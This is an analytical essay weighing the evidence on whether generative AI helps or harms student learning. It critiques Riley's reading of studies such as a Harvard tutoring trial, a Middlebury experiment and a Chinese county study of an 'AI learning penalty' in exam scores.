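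Students don't always defer to AI, either. *Do Students Rely on AI* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes, and concluded that they had not relied on it too much. In 46 conversations, students ignored correct suggestions and got the answer wrong. In another 66, the largest group, they followed correct guidance and still reached a wrong answer. These students accepted good advice but couldn't use it, which is a reason not to treat reliance as a measure of learning.

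### Two experiments in which students with AI learned more

In 2025, Kestin and colleagues published *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a randomized trial in Harvard's introductory physics course. Students took one lesson at home with a GPT-4 tutor the researchers had designed for teaching, and another in class, where they learned through activities instead of a lecture. They learned about twice as much from the AI lesson.

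This was one small study of unusually able students, so the result may not hold for thirteen-year-olds, but those limits don't account for the result. The class was also a tougher comparison than the textbook in the Turkish trial, because it used active learning, which is supposed to be good teaching.

The Harvard trial does little to weaken Riley's argument about offloading, because students were using a system designed to tutor them, not asking a chatbot to do their homework. It does more to weaken his other argument, that language models can't tutor because they don't understand what a student is thinking. The students learned physics from GPT-4, whether or not it understood their thinking. This makes his advice to Lake that schools should probably never use such models as tutors look much too confident.

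An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT challenges the offloading argument more directly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont. They assigned each student an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and gave everyone up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in half of the computer labs could use AI, while the rest could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then took a short test and returned about a week later for another test and a new essay, all without help.

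Students in the AI labs scored 7.2 points higher than the others on the immediate test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 standard deviations). The other students averaged 56.3% and 50% on the two tests. The later gain is less certain, because a difference that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if AI had no effect. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays unaided in the second session, with similar uncertainty.

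Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, nobody admitted breaking the rules and the proctors saw no violations, so the smaller, delayed gain is easier to trust as a measure of learning.

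Contractor and Reyes then read the ChatGPT logs to see how students had used AI. They classified 61% of AI users as working with the tool, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and 9% as having it do the work, mainly by drafting the essay. Another 27% did both. The students who had AI do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better. The students who asked for explanations stayed ahead of the group without AI on the tests.

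This result illustrates Riley's argument very well, but it rests on very few people. If about half of the 211 students could use AI and about 70% of those did, then 9% of users is six or seven students. The students also chose how to use the tool, so those who had it write for them may have differed from the others to begin with. In the July version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes sorted the same logs differently and put 32% of users in the group that had AI do the work, so the size of that group depends heavily on how researchers classify the logs. The students who did both don't fit Riley's argument well, since they handed over some of their writing and still outscored the group without AI on both tests.

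### Whether the same standard would exclude the Turkish trial

Riley's supporters could fairly object that the Middlebury experiment was unlike ordinary homework. The students had put their phones away, proctors were watching, and finishing early gained them almost nothing because they couldn't leave. They also earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, so they had a direct incentive to learn the material. With ordinary homework, a student can have ChatGPT write the essay in five minutes and spend the rest of the evening on something else.

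Contractor and Reyes explicitly distinguish between how much AI changes the time students spend studying and how much it changes what they learn in a given amount of time, and they set out to measure only the second. Their result therefore leaves open the possibility that students learn more per minute with AI but less overall, because they stop studying sooner.

Yet the Turkish trial has most of the same limitations. It also took place under supervision, in a fixed period, with a chat window the researchers had built. It covered one school and four sessions, and unlike the Middlebury experiment, it had no delayed test. Anyone who rejects the Middlebury result as artificial and brief should also reject the Turkish one, which is Riley's best experimental evidence.

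It makes more sense to accept both results and ask why they differ. The Turkish students were solving problems with definite answers. Their practice scores counted toward their grades, and most of them asked GPT Base for the answers. The Middlebury students had to understand a topic, and their most common request was for an explanation. The students' ages and the subject could also account for some of the difference, and no experiment has separated these causes. But how the students used the chatbot is the most likely explanation, and it fits what Riley says about how people learn. It doesn't fit the assumption that students with free access to a chatbot will mostly use it to avoid thinking, since most of the Middlebury students didn't do so when they had a reason to learn.

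### A large literature with few good studies

Riley's guide cites a Stanford review of research on AI in K-12 education. As of October 2025, the review's database held more than 800 papers, only 20 of which produced strong causal evidence. The reviewers found no high-quality causal studies of students in American schools. In the research they found, AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but its effects on how they performed without it were mixed.

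In Cognitive Resonance, Riley overstates these findings when he presents them as showing "the complete lack of empirical research" to support AI in education. Some of the mixed results were positive, and the shortage of studies in American schools means there is also little evidence that AI harms American pupils. The review is good evidence against the claim that research has proved AI works in schools, but it doesn't show that AI fails there.

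Riley's criticism of the quality of the research is better supported. In May 2025, he published a post, *Something rotten in AI research*, asking why there were so many shady studies. The same month, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that they combined 51 studies and found "large positive" effects on students' performance. Other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times.

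The journal, owned by the publisher of *Nature*, retracted the meta-analysis in April 2026. In the notice quoted by the Canadian education blogger Stephen Downes (2026), who learned of the retraction from Riley, the editors cited discrepancies that undermined their confidence in the analysis. The authors did not respond to the journal's letters about the retraction. Ben Williamson, an education researcher, objected on the more basic ground that it was premature to publish a meta-analysis only two and a half years after ChatGPT's release (University of Edinburgh, *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education*, 2026).

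The conclusion might not have held even with the discrepancies corrected. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and another favorable one, in work summarized by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado. They found that most of the studies had not fairly compared students with ChatGPT to students without it. If the ChatGPT group also gets a different lesson or more feedback, for example, we can't tell from a higher score what ChatGPT contributed.

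Contractor and Reyes's more selective estimate, based on 14 other studies, is an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is the strongest evidence against a blanket claim that AI reduces learning, but much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots are good for students, because many studies test tools that researchers have restricted or adapted for teaching. In the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes noted that losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the student, as in Turkey, and gains often came where it acted as a coach, as in a Nigerian after-school program where teachers guided students' use of Microsoft's chatbot.

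These averages don't show what students do with homework outside an experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* tries to fill that gap with millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that aren't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on math problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the study can't isolate its effect as cleanly as a randomized trial. But it allows for the possibility, which the Middlebury experiment excluded by design, that students with AI will finish sooner and learn less.

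## The Chinese school study and Riley's "50 percent problem"

Riley now relies most on a study of what happens when teenagers choose their own chatbots and do homework with them for months. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, including 30 months of exams between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers concluded that students' exam scores fell by about a fifth within six months of starting to use AI, a drop they call the AI learning penalty.

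The county has more than a million people and a GDP per person just under $6,000. In June 2025 its education bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI, and more than 96% gave valid answers. The share using it had risen from almost none in 2022 to about 80%. Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek were the most popular. The researchers matched these answers to exam results and to an online homework platform, which logged when students opened and submitted each assignment. The monthly exams were closed-book, so they measured unaided performance.

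### How the comparison works

The researchers had no randomly chosen groups to compare, so they used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period.

Suppose that students who started using AI in September averaged 101 points in August and 83 the following March. Over the same months, the average for students who never used AI fell from 100 to 97, perhaps because the exams got harder. The AI users' average fell by 18 points and the others' by 3, so under this method the estimated effect of AI is a 15-point drop. Without the non-users for comparison, the estimate would have been 18 points.

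The method assumes that, without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved together before the first group started using AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared the students who started in each month with students who had not tried AI by June 2025, then averaged the results.

### What happened to homework and exams

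The researchers report scores as a percentage of the average for students not yet using AI, so a 20% fall means 20 points on a scale where that average is 100. The effects took time to build up, so the table gives both the full effect and the average effect over all the months since students started using AI.

| Outcome | Full effect | Average since starting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homework score | +18% | +11% |
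| Time per assignment | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exams | −20% | −13% |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | −7% |
| College entrance exam | −18% | −7% |

The full effects on homework and monthly exams are averages for six to ten months after students started. The full effects on entrance exams are for students who had started at least two years earlier.

Students using AI finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64 and got better homework marks, but their monthly exam scores slipped a little in the first month and kept falling for about half a year. In the Turkish trial, the loss appeared within a single session. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the decline was slower in China because students with general-purpose chatbots need time to learn how to hand over their homework, whereas researchers had set up a tool for the Turkish students. Entrance-exam scores fell more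 slowly than monthly exam scores because entrance exams cover several years of material, much of which recent AI users had learned without AI.

The monthly penalty was largest in social sciences, at about 27%, followed by science and math at 22%, English at 17% and Chinese at 9%. Students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24%, compared with 17% in grades 10 to 12, where teachers said students had more supervised work. Boys lost somewhat more than girls, mostly because they reported using AI for more hours. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

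One result contradicts Riley's prediction of a spiral in which the gap between strong and weak students widens. In this county the gap narrowed, because the third of students with the highest scores before AI lost 24%, while the lowest third lost 16%. The top third were also slightly more likely than the bottom third to start using AI.

### Riley's figures

In 2024 Laurence Holt coined the phrase "the 5 percent problem" for the small share of students who use educational software as intended and so benefit from it. Riley's "50 percent problem" refers instead to harm from AI. Students need no persuading to use AI, and he estimates that it is harming half of them.

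The number comes from the study's measure of homework outsourcing, which means having AI complete an assignment instead of doing it yourself. Because the researchers couldn't see what students typed, they inferred outsourcing from how long assignments took. Students without AI almost always took at least 50 minutes, so the researchers counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully.

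| Measure | All AI users | Users after five months | Share of all students, if 80% use AI for that long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsourcing (under 50 minutes) | 58% | 81% | 65% |
| Full outsourcing (under 45 minutes) | 34% | 50% | 40% |

In his August essay, Riley wrote that about 50% of all students had fully outsourced their homework. The study's 50% refers only to students who had used AI for more than five months. They would make up 40% of all students if every user had reached that point, but many hadn't, because uptake sped up in September 2024 and again in January 2025. In the September version for Education Next, Riley changed the wording to half of "these students," meaning those who had started using AI, which is much closer to the study's finding.

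Riley calls 50% a conservative estimate of how many students AI harms, because the researchers attribute most of the loss to the larger group who took less than 50 minutes. This is a reasonable defense of the slogan, since about 65% of students would eventually be outsourcing on the broader measure. Half is a plausible estimate of the share of students who lose out, though not of the share who had stopped doing their own homework.

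A bigger problem is that his summary of the exam results presents estimates for long-term AI users as if they covered all students. In August he wrote that overall student performance had fallen by 24% on the monthly exams and 18% on the entrance exams. The September essay correctly assigns the 24% to the high-school entrance exam, but still describes it as a fall in "overall student performance." Both figures are estimates for students who had used AI for at least two years, and few students in the county had used it that long. The average AI user lost about 7% on the entrance exams. For the monthly exams, the researchers estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average across all students, including non-users, by 9.9%. The August essay explains further down that the 24% and 18% apply to early users, but someone who read only the summary would think that the whole county had lost two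 or three times as much as it had.

Riley also compares the fall in monthly exam scores of 1.4 standard deviations with American pandemic losses of about 0.25 in math and 0.13 in reading. He says the comparison is far from exact. The 1.4 figure uses each student's average over seven to nine subjects. These averages are much less spread out than scores in any one subject because a student's good and bad subjects partly cancel out. The same fall in raw scores therefore looks about twice as large in standard deviations. For math alone, Strömberg and colleagues put the loss at 0.84.

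The pandemic figures also cover all students, whereas the 0.84 figure for math covers students who had used AI for six to ten months. The fall across the whole county was about half the full penalty for AI users. Halving the math figure gives roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which would still be worse than the pandemic loss, but by far less than the nearly sixfold difference in Riley's numbers.

### Whether AI caused the fall

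The finding depends on students' recall, in a survey, of when they first used AI. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for their AI apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if students had dated their first use too late, their scores would have started falling before the date they gave, but the scores didn't. Dating it too early would make the decline look slower but wouldn't change its eventual size. Some students may also have hidden their AI use, since their own teachers sent them the survey. Counting those students as non-users would make the penalty look smaller than it was.

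A more serious worry is that students chose whether to use AI. Beforehand, the two groups' exam scores differed by about 0.2% and moved in parallel, and their family backgrounds were much alike. But something else could have happened to some students just as they started using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of parents who leave home to find work. Their children might turn to a chatbot for help and do worse at school for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

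The researchers reply that if events like this were common, they would also show up among students without AI. Only five of those students had their average fall by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that such events probably played a very minor role, and concludes that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate. Still, it is surprising that teenagers' scores were this steady, even averaged over many subjects, which is a reason to repeat the analysis on another school system's records.

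The comparison group may be unusual, because only one student in five had still never used AI by June 2025. The researchers reran the analysis after adding students who hadn't started using AI yet to this group, and got the same 20% fall. However, the new estimates and margins of error match the original ones to two decimal places for exams, homework scores and homework time. That is odd if the comparison group changed, so this check may be weaker than it seems. Other statistical methods also gave a fall of about 20%.

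Teachers write and grade the monthly exams, so they might have made the exams easier as their classes got weaker. To check, the researchers looked at exams that used the same questions in every school in the county. The penalty on those exams was about 23%. The researchers also found no sign that students without AI did worse when more of their classmates used it.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, a podcast episode with the researcher Alyssa Van Camp, raises a related concern, that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The monthly exams often resemble the homework, so a student who skips the homework misses practice on nearly the same questions, and his exam score could exaggerate how much general knowledge he has lost. The entrance exams are better tests, since outside experts write them and two graders mark each written answer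 without knowing whose it is. But students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether the two groups' scores had been moving together, as they could with the monthly exams.

Students saved two to three hours of homework a week, only 5 or 6% of their study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. To explain such a large drop, Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most studying because it works like retrieval practice, that students who skip it learn less from the next lesson, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other schoolwork too. These explanations fit Riley's view that the thinking matters more than the hours, but the study didn't test them separately.

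Such a large fall could go unnoticed across the county because each teacher saw only one subject, where a 20% drop is not so rare, and because until mid-2024 so few students used AI that the county average had fallen by only about 3%. Students and parents could see the drop in every subject, but it was gradual and the homework marks were excellent.

Together, these checks make it likely that AI caused most of the fall in this county. They provide weaker evidence for its exact size, and they can't show how large it would be in a richer place or one where exams matter less.

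### The students who kept doing their homework

About a fifth of longer-term AI users still spent 50 minutes or more on an assignment. They got higher homework marks than students without AI who took equally long, so they were evidently using it for homework. The two groups' exam scores were about the same, and the AI users hadn't been unusually strong students beforehand. The researchers conclude that AI doesn't make homework time less effective for students who still spend as long on it.

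The Economist, which brought the study wide attention in August, concluded from this that AI can make learning more productive for people who use it intelligently. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that students who use AI do at least as well as others if you control for study time.

Riley replied that controlling for study time erases the study's main finding, and he is right. The students who used AI had spent as long on homework as everyone else before they started using it. If AI lowers exam scores by reducing how much students work, comparing only students who did the same amount of work leaves out the harm. Sheremeta (2026) makes a similar mistake in *Economics of Everyday Life #3* when he writes that effort was the variable and the tool was not, because effort fell after students got the tool.

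Riley's other reply, that the studious AI users are too few to matter, is weaker. He cites figures from Strömberg showing that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes or more on their homework, each in a single month. That is a good reason to dismiss a spike at the far end of one chart, where a few AI users seemed to do especially well. But the researchers' conclusion is about the students who took between 50 and 65 minutes, who make up about a fifth of longer-term users.

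Still, these students only achieved equal exam scores, so The Economist's claim that AI made their learning more productive goes too far. The study shows that some teenagers can use ordinary chatbots for homework with little or no harm, but not how to get the rest to do so. These students may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI, and the researchers warn that simply making others spend longer on homework might not work. They suggest telling students about the penalty, giving closed-book exams more weight, and having parents and teachers monitor how long students spend on homework rather than the marks it gets.

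### Newer tools and the reliance on one study

Another objection is that the harm may be temporary. The penalty after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. It fell by a similar amount among students who had all started in October 2022, so the improvement didn't come from a change in which students used AI. The researchers think students or teachers may have been adapting.

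Riley answers that AI agents may reverse this trend, and that even a smaller penalty does more damage if it affects more students. The county's data support the second point, because the average loss across all students roughly tripled in the last year of the study as AI spread. But wider use can't keep increasing the total harm for long, because 80% of students already use AI, so the number of users can grow by at most a quarter. The penalty, meanwhile, had shrunk by about a third in little more than two years. If it keeps shrinking, the total harm will eventually fall too, once recent users have felt the full effect. Any prediction about whether agents will prevent that is a guess, since the data stop in June 2025.

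Riley also anticipates the complaint that he relies on a single study from China. He says he asked three education researchers, whom he doesn't name, to review its methods, and all three approved. He challenges AI's supporters to produce equally rigorous evidence of long-term benefits in ordinary schools, and says the Harvard physics trial doesn't qualify. The challenge is fair, but a lack of evidence for benefits doesn't tell us whether the Chinese result holds elsewhere. The World Bank article describes the study as careful and rigorous, and calls for many more like it in other places.

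The best support from outside China comes from *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the study of a commercial math platform. FutureEd reports that after ChatGPT's release, American students spent less and less time on word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, but about as long as before on graphing problems, which they can't. By late 2025, time on word problems had fallen by 31% among high-school students, 27% among college students, and only 9% among middle-school students. In China, by contrast, the youngest students lost the most. The shift away from doing the work appears in both countries, but the age group it affects most seems to differ.
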